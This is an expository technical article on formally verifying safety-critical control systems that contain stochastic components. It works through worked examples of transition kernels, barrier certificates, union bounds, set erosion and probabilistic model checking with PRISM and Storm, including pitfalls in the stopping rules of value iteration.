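# Formal verification of stochastic components in safety-critical control systems

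## Components whose next state is random

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, usually with software that searches for or checks the proof. Engineers apply it to control systems, which read sensors, choose a command and send it to a motor, valve or rudder many times a second. It matters most in safety-critical systems, where a failure could kill or injure someone or do other serious damage. The classical methods were developed for programs and circuits that behave the same way every time. Many control systems, however, contain a stochastic component, which may behave differently when the same situation recurs. Engineers can at best predict how likely each behavior is. Such a component changes what a proof about the whole system can establish.

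### States, runs and the transition kernel

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next. A simple model of an aircraft taxiing to a runway might include only its distance from the centre line and its heading. An action is a command that the controller issues. A transition is the system's move from its present state to a successor in one time step. A run is the sequence of states from the start onwards. The safe set contains the states that the designer marks as acceptable, and a run is safe if it never leaves that set. The horizon is the number of steps that a safety claim covers, which may be the length of one taxi or unlimited.

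Control theorists usually write a transition as an equation, such as x′ = F(x, u, v) in Laurenti and Lahijanian's *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023). Here x is the current state, u is the action, x′ is the next state, and v is random noise drawn independently at each step. Because v is random, the same state and action can lead to different next states. The transition kernel T(A | x, u) gives the probability that the next state falls in the set A when action u is taken in state x. A deterministic system is the special case in which, for each state and action, the kernel assigns probability 1 to a single next state.

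The equation and the kernel describe the same thing. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, shows both for a heated room. With the heater off, the next temperature is 0.6 times the present one, minus 0.4, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, which represents the effects of the weather and the people using the room. From 15 °C, the kernel is therefore a bell curve centred on 8.6 °C, or on 26.1 °C if the heater is on. A normal distribution gives some probability to any interval, however remote, so a proof about this room has to cover every temperature at each step. Without the noise, each curve would shrink to a single point, and the proof would have only one number to check at each step.

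"Kernel" has a second meaning in this field. Programmers use the word for the small privileged core of an operating system, and safety engineers similarly use "safety kernel" for a small, human-readable piece of deterministic code that decides whether a larger program's output may take effect. From here on, "kernel" means only the transition kernel, which is a table or formula of probabilities, and "safety gate" means the deciding code.

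### Where the randomness comes from

The oldest source of randomness is noise in sensors and actuators. Readings from a radar altimeter scatter around the true height, so even a fixed control rule issues slightly random commands, and actuators add their own scatter. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) includes a test environment in which an agent dodges two obstacles on a grid, with a "slickness" parameter that sets the probability of the agent staying where it is. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives unreliable sensors and actuators as one reason robots need stochastic models.

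Faults can make a component random even if it was designed to be deterministic. In November 2025 Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event had shown that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. Kammel and Philip (2025), reporting for Bloomberg, identified the airline as JetBlue and put the fleet at about 6,000 jets. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports that an A320 pitched down without a command and lost a little altitude while the autopilot stayed engaged. The directive names a malfunction of one flight-control computer as a "possible contributing factor" but does not mention radiation, so the link between radiation and the event rests on Airbus's account. EASA judged that, in the worst case, such a fault could move the elevator far enough to exceed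 the airframe's structural limits. A kernel for a computer exposed to such faults assigns a probability very close to 1 to the intended next state and the small remainder to other states. Modellers often assume that hardware fails at a constant rate, so that the time until the next failure follows an exponential distribution.

Learned perception errs far more often. TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its angle to that line. The network is deterministic and always gives the same estimate for the same image. But the same aircraft position can produce many different images, depending on light and weather, and which one the camera captures is random. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled this randomness as a kernel,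 using counts of the network's correct and incorrect estimates. They divided the heading into three classes and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. Of the 7,035 images whose true class was 0, the network put 4,748 in class 0, which gives a probability of 0.675 for a correct estimate, and it put nearly all the others in class 1. It classified images of class 2 correctly with probability 0.516 and mistook them for class 0 with probability 0.377.

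Each estimate leads the controller to one command, and each command moves the aircraft to one new position. To find the probability of a given successor, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the estimates that lead there. The loop as a whole is then stochastic, although the controller and the aircraft's dynamics are deterministic. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) make this point about such systems generally in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They also report that the counts for TaxiNet depend heavily on the images. Its heading estimates were right 91.25% of the time on a bright set of images and 53.87% on a dark one, so they build one kernel for each lighting condition.

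Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, often produces a controller that assigns a probability to each action and then draws one at random. Gross and Spieker analysed a controller trained on a simplified version of the video game *Crazy Climber*, in which a climber must avoid falling objects. The probability that the climber is ever hit was 0 when the controller always took its most probable action, and 1 when it drew its actions at random. With no limit on the number of steps, even a dangerous move that is rarely drawn can be certain to happen eventually. In their other two environments, both ways of choosing actions gave the same probabilities, so drawing actions at random does not always make a controller less safe.

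Robotics has moved towards diffusion and flow-matching policies, which start from random numbers and refine them over several rounds into an action. According to *CS-Pi* (2026), one such model, trained once on a broad set of demonstrations, can pick and place objects, open drawers and fold clothes. *PACT* (2026) explains that the refinement in a flow-matching policy is deterministic and turns each starting value into one action, so all the randomness is in the initial draw.

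Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo combines a policy of this type with a language model. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a vision-language model first writes out its reasoning about the scene one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a second network then turns Gaussian noise into values for acceleration and curvature, which determine the car's path. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and commonly samples from that distribution, so both steps can introduce randomness. The developers' paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports that the whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for forty reasoning tokens and fewer than 9 for five rounds of refinement. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that the model generates a single trajectory by default, so the path depends on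 one draw. Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the output repeatable, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) obtained identical trajectories from Alpamayo this way, but repeatability does not establish that the output is safe.

### Probability and nondeterminism

A system can also have several possible next states whose probabilities nobody knows. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism and distinguish it from probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a children's board game. The player throws a die with four fruits, a basket and a raven on its faces, and each face has probability 1/6. If the basket comes up, the player may take any fruit still on the trees, and this choice has no assigned probability. In a control system, such choices may be made by a human operator, another vehicle, an attacker,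 or a controller that nobody has designed yet. An analyst who doesn't know how a choice between two options will be made, and so assigns each a probability of one half, is making a claim about the world that may be false.

In a Markov chain, the probability distribution over next states depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices. Each state has one or more available actions, and the chosen action determines the distribution over next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

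For example, a taxiing aircraft can be in one of three states: near the centre line, near the edge, or off the taxiway. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| State | Action | Next: centre | Next: edge | Next: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | continue | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Edge | steer gently | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Edge | steer hard | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Off | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

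The controller has a choice of action only at the edge. Hard steering usually brings the aircraft back at once but overshoots one time in ten; gentle steering is slower and seldom fails. The policy "always steer gently" removes the third row and leaves a Markov chain. A policy can also be random. If the controller picks either action with equal probability, the new edge row is the average of the two old ones, with entries 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06. For any random policy, the new row is the sum of the old rows, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks that action. The last row is a modelling device that keeps the aircraft off the taxiway once it has left, so that the probability of being in that state after n steps equals the probability of having failed at some point during them.

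### Two questions about safety

Whether such a system can ever leave the safe set depends, in a finite model, only on which successors have a probability above zero. In the example, the aircraft can leave the taxiway under every policy. If the 0.02 in the second row were zero, the aircraft could never leave the taxiway under gentle steering, and the two safe states would form an inductive invariant, a set that contains the start state and that no transition leaves.

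The other question is how likely the system is to leave the safe set within a given horizon. Laurenti and Lahijanian define probabilistic safety as the probability, from the worst permitted starting state, that every state from step 0 to step H lies in the safe set, and treat it as a generalisation of invariance. For the aircraft, starting at the centre, the chance of failure is as follows.

| Policy at the edge | Within 2 steps | Within 100 steps |
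|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 0.2% | 27% |
| Coin toss | 0.6% | 50% |
| Always hard | 1.0% | 60% |

To fail within two steps, the aircraft must drift to the edge, with probability 0.1, and then leave, with probability 0.02 under gentle steering. Multiplying these gives a failure probability of 0.002. The hundred-step figures show why a failure probability means little without the number of steps it covers. With no limit on the number of steps, all three policies fail with probability 1.

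This situation is common, and the heated room is an example. Normally distributed noise will eventually push the room out of any bounded range of safe temperatures. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that with unbounded additive noise of this kind, the probability of staying safe forever is 0. The yes-or-no question therefore has the same answer for a good design and a bad one, and only the question about probability distinguishes them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that many technical standards in industry already rely on safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

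When a choice is left open, the probability of failure is a range. If nothing is known about how the controller steers at the edge, its chance of failure within 100 steps is between 27% and 60%, since always steering gently is the best possible policy here and always steering hard is the worst. Verification tools therefore check either whether a bound holds for every policy or whether some policy achieves it. A bound for every policy covers even controllers that have not been trained yet, but it is pessimistic because the figure remains 60% even if the controller installed in the aircraft never steers hard.

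Real systems have far too many states for a table, so researchers have proposed several competing methods. Some compute the failure probability from a model, and others look for a function of the state whose expected value, checked one step at a time, bounds the risk over a whole run. Mathiesen (2026), in *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, finds that methods of these two types tend either to scale badly or to give loose bounds. A third group estimates the probability from sampled runs. Other methods leave the random component unproved and instead verify only the code around it, use a shield to block its risky actions, or attach a monitor that raises an alarm during operation.

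## What a check on each transition proves, with one successor and with many

To prove safety, engineers look for a per-transition check, a condition on a state and its successors that implies safety over many steps. They can't check every run individually, because a run can go on forever and a system with a continuous state has infinitely many possible runs. For a deterministic system, a per-transition check can prove safety over an unlimited number of steps. When the successor is random, the same check often fails, and its replacements usually give only a probability of safety over a limited number of steps.

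### Safety by induction

Write f(x) for the single successor of a state x in a deterministic system. Suppose an engineer has found a set S of states such that

- every possible start state is in S,
- for every state x in S, the successor f(x) is also in S, and
- S contains no unsafe state.

The run begins in S. If it is in S at step n, it is still in S at step n + 1, because no transition leads out of S. By induction, the run is in S at every step, so S is called an inductive invariant. Since S contains no unsafe state, the run is always safe. The proof requires only a condition on single steps, so it needs neither a time horizon nor a list of runs.

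The hard part is finding S. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, point out that a property can hold in every state the system reaches and still not be inductive. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall 10 metres away. It starts at position 0 with a speed of 4 metres per step, and the brakes take 1 off the speed after each step, so it passes through positions 4, 7 and 9 and stops at 10 without hitting the wall. But the set "position at most 10" fails the check, because the check covers every state in the set, including states the cart never reaches. One of these is position 10 with speed 3, whose successor is at position 13.

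The usual remedy is to strengthen the property until it is inductive. A cart at speed v needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres to stop. Let S be the set of states in which the position plus this stopping distance is at most 10. Each step adds v metres to the position and removes v metres from the stopping distance, so the sum stays the same and no transition leaves S. The start state is in S, since 0 + 10 = 10, and no state in S is beyond the wall.

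### Barrier certificates

When the state consists of real numbers, a formula is the practical way to describe S. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) proposed using a function B of the state, with S as the states where B is zero or negative. Hybrid systems move continuously with occasional jumps, such as when a controller changes mode. B is a barrier certificate if it is positive on every unsafe state, it is zero or negative on every start state, and the system can never take it from zero or below to a positive value. For jumps, this last condition is the induction step again: if B is at most 0 before the jump, it must be at most 0 after it. For continuous motion, it is enough that the motion does not increase B at any state.

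Their paper also gives a looser test for continuous motion, which examines only the states where B is 0. That test is unsound as they state it. Suppose x starts at −1 and increases at a constant rate of 1, every state from 1 upwards is unsafe, and B = x³. B is 0 only at x = 0, where its rate of change, 3x², is also 0, so B passes the test even though x reaches the unsafe region. Checking every state exposes the error, because B is increasing everywhere except at x = 0.

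For systems that move in discrete steps, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, require B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state. They also prove that, conversely, every safe deterministic system of this type has a barrier certificate, namely the function that is 0 on all reachable states and 1 on all others. This doesn't help find a certificate, because working out the reachable states is the original problem. Prajna and Jadbabaie make the search practical by restricting B to polynomials. They replace the condition that a polynomial is never negative with the stricter condition that it is a sum of squares, which a standard optimisation program can test while it looks for the coefficients. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, with a certificate of a higher degree or another form.

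### One example with two kinds of noise

Consider a system with a single number x as its state, which might be a vehicle's distance from its intended path. At each step the controller halves the distance and a disturbance w adds to it:

x′ = 0.5x + w

The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, the run starts at 0, and the system takes ten steps a second.

Suppose first that w is random but never larger than 0.4 in either direction. From any safe state, half the distance lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the successor lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Each state now has many successors, but all of them are safe, so the induction works as before with "every successor" in place of "the successor". The safe set is therefore an inductive invariant, and the system stays safe forever, however w is distributed within its range.

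The matching barrier function is B = x² − 1, which is positive exactly on the unsafe states. It fails the requirement that B never increase, because from x = 0 the disturbance can raise x² from 0 to 0.16. Prajna and Jadbabaie's more flexible conditions for jumps require B(x′) ≤ c·B(x) for a fixed constant c ≥ 0 that the designer chooses. With c = 0.5 the inequality holds at every state, so if B is zero or negative, it stays zero or negative.

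Now let w be Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Its magnitude is usually much smaller than 0.4 but has no upper limit. From x = 0, the state leaves the safe set in one step only if w exceeds ten standard deviations in magnitude, which has probability 1.5 × 10⁻²³. Enlarging the interval never makes this probability zero, so no bounded set is an inductive invariant. The risk is higher from every other safe state, so the probability of surviving n steps is at most (1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. Like the heated room, the system leaves the safe set with probability 1 over an unlimited horizon, though on average this takes roughly 700 million years.

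A better controller can't restore the guarantee that the state stays in the safe set. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give an example in which the controller can set the state to any value before Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 is added, and the safe set again runs from −1 to 1. Even with the best choice, 0, the state has at least a 30% chance of leaving the safe set at every step. They therefore study the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) does the same for Gaussian disturbances.

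### Three checks for a random successor

Three kinds of per-transition check can replace "the successor is in S". Each must hold at every state in the safe set.

| Check | Noise of at most 0.4 | Gaussian noise | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible successor is safe | holds | fails | safety for ever |
| The probability of leaving in one step is at most p | holds with p = 0 | holds with p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | failure within n steps has probability at most n × p |
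| The expected value of a chosen function obeys a bound | depends on the function | depends on the function | an upper bound on the probability of failure |

Checking every possible successor gives the strongest conclusion and requires only a limit on the noise, not its probabilities. This check is hard to improve on where such a limit physically exists, as with an actuator that has mechanical stops, but it can be far too strict elsewhere. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) object in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* that worst-case reasoning may treat runs of probability zero as plausible.

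A worst-case proof can cover Gaussian noise only if it assumes a bound on the noise. In the example, the induction works as long as w never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. The probability that w exceeds this bound is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ at each step, so over an hour, which is 36,000 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is about 2%. The induction therefore proves that the system stays safe for an hour with a probability of at least about 98%, rather than that it stays safe forever.

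The expected-value check uses a function that is small at the start and large on unsafe states. If the function's average value hardly grows from one step to the next, a run can only rarely reach an unsafe state. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* covers the deterministic condition as well as this one, which it uses to derive an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

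### How a small risk per step adds up

The check on the one-step exit probability seems the most natural replacement, and it is the easiest to apply. In the example, the worst safe states are the two ends of the interval. From x = 1 the average successor is 0.5, so the run leaves the interval if the noise exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. The probability of this is p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and this bound is valid throughout because the exit probability is no larger from any other safe state.

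A run that fails within an hour must leave the safe set for the first time at one of the 36,000 steps, and the probability of this is at most p at each step. Adding these bounds gives 36,000 × 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability of failure within an hour is at most about 1%. This addition, called a union bound, is valid even if the events at different steps depend on each other.

The true risk is far smaller. For this simple system, a formula gives the distribution of the state at every step. Neustroev and colleagues write it out for the same equation with noise ten times as large. With the smaller noise here, the state is normally distributed around 0, and its standard deviation rises from 0.1 after one step to a limit of 0.115. At that limit, the ends of the safe set are 8.66 standard deviations from 0, so the probability of being outside it at any given step is at most 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Summed over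 36,000 steps, this comes to at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, about 60 billion times less than 1%.

Both calculations use a union bound over the same 36,000 steps. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about the system's state before each step.

| Distance from 0 | Probability of leaving in the next step | Long-run probability of being at least this far out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 |
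| 0.25 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.75 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The 1% figure would be about right for a system that was at the edge before each of its 36,000 steps. The actual system spends 97% of its time within 0.25 of the centre, where the one-step risk is at least 200 billion times lower. Even a run that starts at the edge moves to about 0.5 in one step and to about 0.25 in the next. Its total risk over the hour is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, because it is exposed to the worst one-step risk only once. The design is safe because it pulls the system towards the centre, and a bound on the one-step exit probability leaves out this pull.

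In other systems the check gives no useful guarantee. Laurenti and Lahijanian plot a case in which the state drifts, x′ = x + v, with the same Gaussian noise and safe set. From x = 1 the state leaves the safe set in the next step with probability one half, so the check guarantees a safety probability of 0 over ten steps. A well-chosen polynomial, used in an expected-value check, guarantees 0.8275 for any start between −0.25 and 0.25. The true probability is above 0.98.

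A high probability of safety at each step does not guarantee safety over the whole run, because small risks accumulate. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, warn that controllers built on such short-term conditions can therefore be unsafe over a longer time. They propose computing the long-term probability of safety in advance, as a function of the state, and having the controller keep that probability from falling below a chosen level. The controller still checks only a short time ahead, but the probability it maintains covers the rest of the run. The heavy computation moves to the advance stage, and for most systems there is no simple formula for this probability.

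### What one observed transition can show

Watching a deterministic system run also reveals different things from watching a random one. In the noise-free system x′ = 0.5x, each state has only one successor, so a single accurate observation shows whether x² increases from that state. If x² rises even once, the condition that it never increases is false, and the certificate built on that condition is invalid.

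With Gaussian noise, the corresponding condition is that the expected value of x² after the step is no higher than the current x². The condition holds at x = 0.2, where x² is 0.04 and its expected value after one step is 0.02. Yet about 16% of transitions from this state increase x², so an observer who rejected the condition at the first increase would soon reject a valid one. A decrease does not confirm the condition either, because a system that violates it will also produce decreases.

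*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot that climbs towards a target in steps of 0.01 and sometimes slips back by the same distance. On most of the route it slips with probability 1/4, so it gains 0.005 per step on average, the minimum its certificate requires. If the robot slips more often on a steep middle section, the certificate's condition fails there. A single backward step can occur whether or not the condition holds.

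A single observed transition can still be evidence against the condition that a function's expected value doesn't rise. If the function is never negative and meets this condition, the probability that it jumps to at least 100 times its current value in one step is at most 1/100. Such a jump casts doubt on the condition without refuting it, and a statistical test can combine this evidence over many steps. Conditions on the function's value at a given state, such as "at least 1 on unsafe states", are easier to test because, as Giacobbe and colleagues note, one counterexample refutes them with no risk of a false alarm.

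### Verifying the noise-free system on a smaller set

Using the distribution of the state worked well in the running example because the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. In *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) extend part of that advantage to nonlinear systems with a method they call set erosion, which separates the random part of the problem from the deterministic part.

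Each random run can be compared with a companion run that has the same start and no noise. The safe set can then be shrunk by removing every state within a distance r of its edge. If the companion run stays inside the shrunken set and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two runs stay less than r apart at every step up to the horizon, then the random run stays inside the original set with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary inductive invariant or barrier certificate can prove that the companion run stays inside the shrunken set, so tools built for deterministic systems become usable again.

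The depth depends on the noise and on a number L, which limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. If two states are a distance d apart, their noise-free successors are at most L × d apart. For a state with one dimension, a horizon of T steps and noise of standard deviation σ, Liu and colleagues obtain the depth at step t from

r² = 2σ² × (1 − L²ᵗ)/(1 − L²) × ln(2T/δ)

The middle factor describes how past noise builds up and fades. The margin depends on the horizon T because the proof applies a union bound over the steps. Here T appears only inside the logarithm, so a run ten times longer needs only a slightly larger margin.

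In the running example, L is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. For a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, the depth is 0.80 after one step and soon settles at 0.92, which leaves only the interval from about −0.08 to 0.08 of the safe set. The noise-free run from 0 stays at 0, so the proof succeeds. It also works for any start within 0.40 of the centre, because the noise-free state halves quickly enough to stay inside the shrinking set. The smallest hourly failure probability the method can certify for a start at 0 is 3.7 × 10⁻¹². This is 22 times the figure from the exact distribution, but nearly three billion times lower than the 1% from the one-step check. For a target of 10⁻¹², the depth would be 1.02 and nothing would be left of the safe set, even though the system meets that target.

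Their formula gives a smaller depth than worst-case analysis because random disturbances partly cancel, whereas in the worst case every disturbance is as large as its limit and pushes in the same direction. For x′ = 0.99x + w over 100 steps, the worst-case depth is almost ten times the depth from their formula.

They tested the method on this slowly contracting system and found its bounds close to simulated failure rates and much tighter than those of Cosner and colleagues. They also simulated 5,000 runs with a safe interval chosen to keep the failure probability at or below 1 in 1,000, and no run left the interval. This is a reasonable test, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about five failures. In a second experiment, a simulated vehicle steered around three obstacles with a certified failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and 20,000 random runs produced no collisions.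 Failures at exactly the certified rate would have caused about two collisions on average and could easily have caused none, so the guarantee depends much more on the proof than on the simulation.

The method has three main limitations, and the first is its dependence on L. If L is below 1, the effect of past noise fades and the depth levels off. If L is above 1, the depth grows exponentially. With L = 1.1, the middle factor alone makes the depth after 100 steps about 30,000 times the one-step value. Because the formula uses only L, an upper bound, it may give a much deeper margin than necessary for a system that spreads states apart in some places and draws them together in others.

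The noise must also be added to the next state, average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Any bounded noise with mean zero qualifies. TaxiNet's errors do not meet these conditions as they stand, because the network mistakes heading class 0 for class 1 far more often than for class 2. An analyst would first have to move the average error into the noise-free model and then show that the remaining error meets the conditions.

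Finally, the guarantee covers a finite horizon, and the union bound makes the margin wider than necessary when that horizon is long. The union bound also has no counterpart in continuous time, where there are infinitely many moments to add up. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) replaces it with an expected-value argument that covers the whole run at once. For systems that pull states together, this argument is worse over long horizons because its margin is far too wide early in the run. The paper therefore divides the horizon into short intervals, applies the expected-value argument inside each one, and joins the intervals with a union bound.

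## Computing the failure probability from a model

If a system has finitely many states and a known transition kernel, probabilistic model checking can calculate its failure probability, which is the quantity that a safety requirement limits. A per-transition check gives only an upper bound on this probability, and that bound can be billions of times too high. Model checking accounts for every run the model allows, including runs too rare to appear in a simulation, and it doesn't require an invariant or a barrier certificate.

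### Working backwards from the last step

Let pₙ(s) be the probability that a system now in state s reaches an unsafe state within n steps. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. If s is safe, p₀(s) is 0, and for larger n

pₙ(s) = Σ T(s′ | s) × pₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all successors s′. The risk over n steps is thus the average of the successors' risks over n − 1 steps, weighted by how likely each successor is. In an MDP, the analyst computes this average for each action and keeps the smallest to find the risk under the best policy, or the largest for the worst.

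In the taxiing aircraft example, the risk at the edge with one step left is 0.02 under gentle steering and 0.10 under hard steering. With two steps left, the first step of gentle steering returns the aircraft to the centre (probability 0.50), leaves it at the edge (0.48) or ends in failure (0.02), so the risk is 0.50 × 0 + 0.48 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.0296. From the centre, the lowest two-step risk is 0.002, as before.

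| Steps left | Centre, best policy | Edge, best policy | Centre, worst policy | Edge, worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0296 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.0048 | 0.0352 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

Each row depends only on the row above it, so a horizon of 100 steps takes 100 short rounds of calculation. A controller that may choose either of two manoeuvres at each step has 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans, and the recursion finds the best and the worst without listing them all. Engineers used this kind of recursion to compute the advisories of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

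Without a horizon, the same probabilities appear on both sides of the formula, and the recursion becomes a set of equations. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, give a small Markov chain that is easy to solve by hand. An agent tries a task, which succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout the agent tries again with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives up, which counts as failure. If a is the probability of eventual failure from the start and b the probability after a timeout, then

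a = 0.1 + 0.1b and b = 0.5 + 0.5a

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 0.15 + 0.05a, so a = 3/19, or about 15.8%.

### Queries and tools

Engineers usually state the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its main operators are F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". Engineers write "P=?" before a formula to compute the probability that it holds, or "P>=0.995" to check whether that probability is at least 0.995. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies PCTL to a robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store. In the paper's Markov chain, every move drains the battery, risks taking the robot into a forbidden zone and produces a random radiation reading. These are four of the paper's queries.

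| Query | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P=? [F loc=5] | the probability that the robot ever enters a forbidden zone |
| P=? [F<=5 loc=4] | the probability that it completes its mission within five steps |
| P=? [(loc!=5) U (loc=4)] | the probability that it completes its mission without entering a forbidden zone |
| P>=1 [G (sw=2 -> vel=0)] | whether emergency mode always means a full stop |

PRISM and Storm are two widely used programs that answer such queries. In PRISM's modelling language, each command consists of a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. Gentle steering at the edge becomes

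`[gentle] s=1 -> 0.50:(s'=0) + 0.48:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2);`

where states 0, 1 and 2 are the centre, the edge and off the taxiway. For an MDP the user requests a minimum or a maximum. The query "Pmax=? [F<=100 s=2]" would return the 60% risk of always steering hard, and "Pmin=?" the 27% of always steering gently.

### Why the calculation can stop too early

With a fixed horizon, the recursion ends after one round for each step in the horizon. With an unlimited horizon, a large model may have too many equations to solve exactly, so the tool repeats the recursion until the values nearly stop changing. This method is called value iteration, and *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that PRISM and Storm use variations of it by default. After n rounds, the computed value is the probability of failing within n steps, which is a lower bound on the probability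 of ever failing. Tools traditionally stopped when no value changed by more than a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, in one round.

This stopping rule can fail on slow systems. For example, a machine might break down with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, retire safely with the same probability, and otherwise keep running. Its probability of eventually breaking down is one half. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 10⁻⁷ after one round. That change is below the tolerance, so the tool stops and reports a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, which dangerously underestimates the risk.

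In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) showed such errors in two model checkers, PRISM and Storm. For a small MDP whose correct answer was 0.75, both returned 0.7248 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ brought the result to 0.7497, but a user who didn't already know the answer could not have told how far off either figure was. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until the mid-2010s.

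Interval iteration adds a second sequence that starts with a risk of 1 in every undecided state and approaches the true value from above. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the tool stops when the gap is small enough. For the slow machine, the values after one round are 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, so the gap is still almost 1 and the tool continues. It needs about 66 million rounds to compute the answer to within 10⁻⁶. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave a correct answer after roughly 300,000 rounds.

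Their own method, sound value iteration, often finishes sooner. For each state, it tracks the probability f that a run starting there has already failed and the probability u that the run is still undecided. Among the decided runs, the fraction that failed is f/(1 − u). The lowest and highest such fractions over all undecided states bound the probability that a remaining run will fail. For the slow machine, the fraction is 10⁻⁷ divided by 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the method finds the answer, one half, in a single round. On practical benchmarks, the average speed-up was about 20%.

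If a policy can cycle among some states forever without failing or finishing, the upper sequence may get stuck at 1 for those states, because each state's value is computed from the others'. Tools therefore merge such groups of states before starting the iteration.

### Checking the model checker

A model checker is itself a large program and can give wrong results. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible causes: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in third-party libraries. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, so testing could easily have missed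 it.

One remedy is a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on the risk, the certificate is a table with a claimed risk for each state. The claim for an unsafe state must be 1, and the claim for any other state must be at least the probability-weighted average of its successors' claims. This is an expected-value check on each transition, using a table instead of a formula. In the retry example, suppose the claims are 0.16 for the start, 0.58 for the state after a timeout and 0 for success. The start passes because 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.158, which is below 0.16, and the timeout state passes because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58. The probability of failure is therefore at most 16%, whatever program produced the table.

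A certificate for a lower bound must satisfy the reversed inequality and also show that an unsafe state is a finite number of steps away. Without the second condition, a harmless state that always returns to itself could be assigned a failure probability of 1, because the average over its successors would also be 1.

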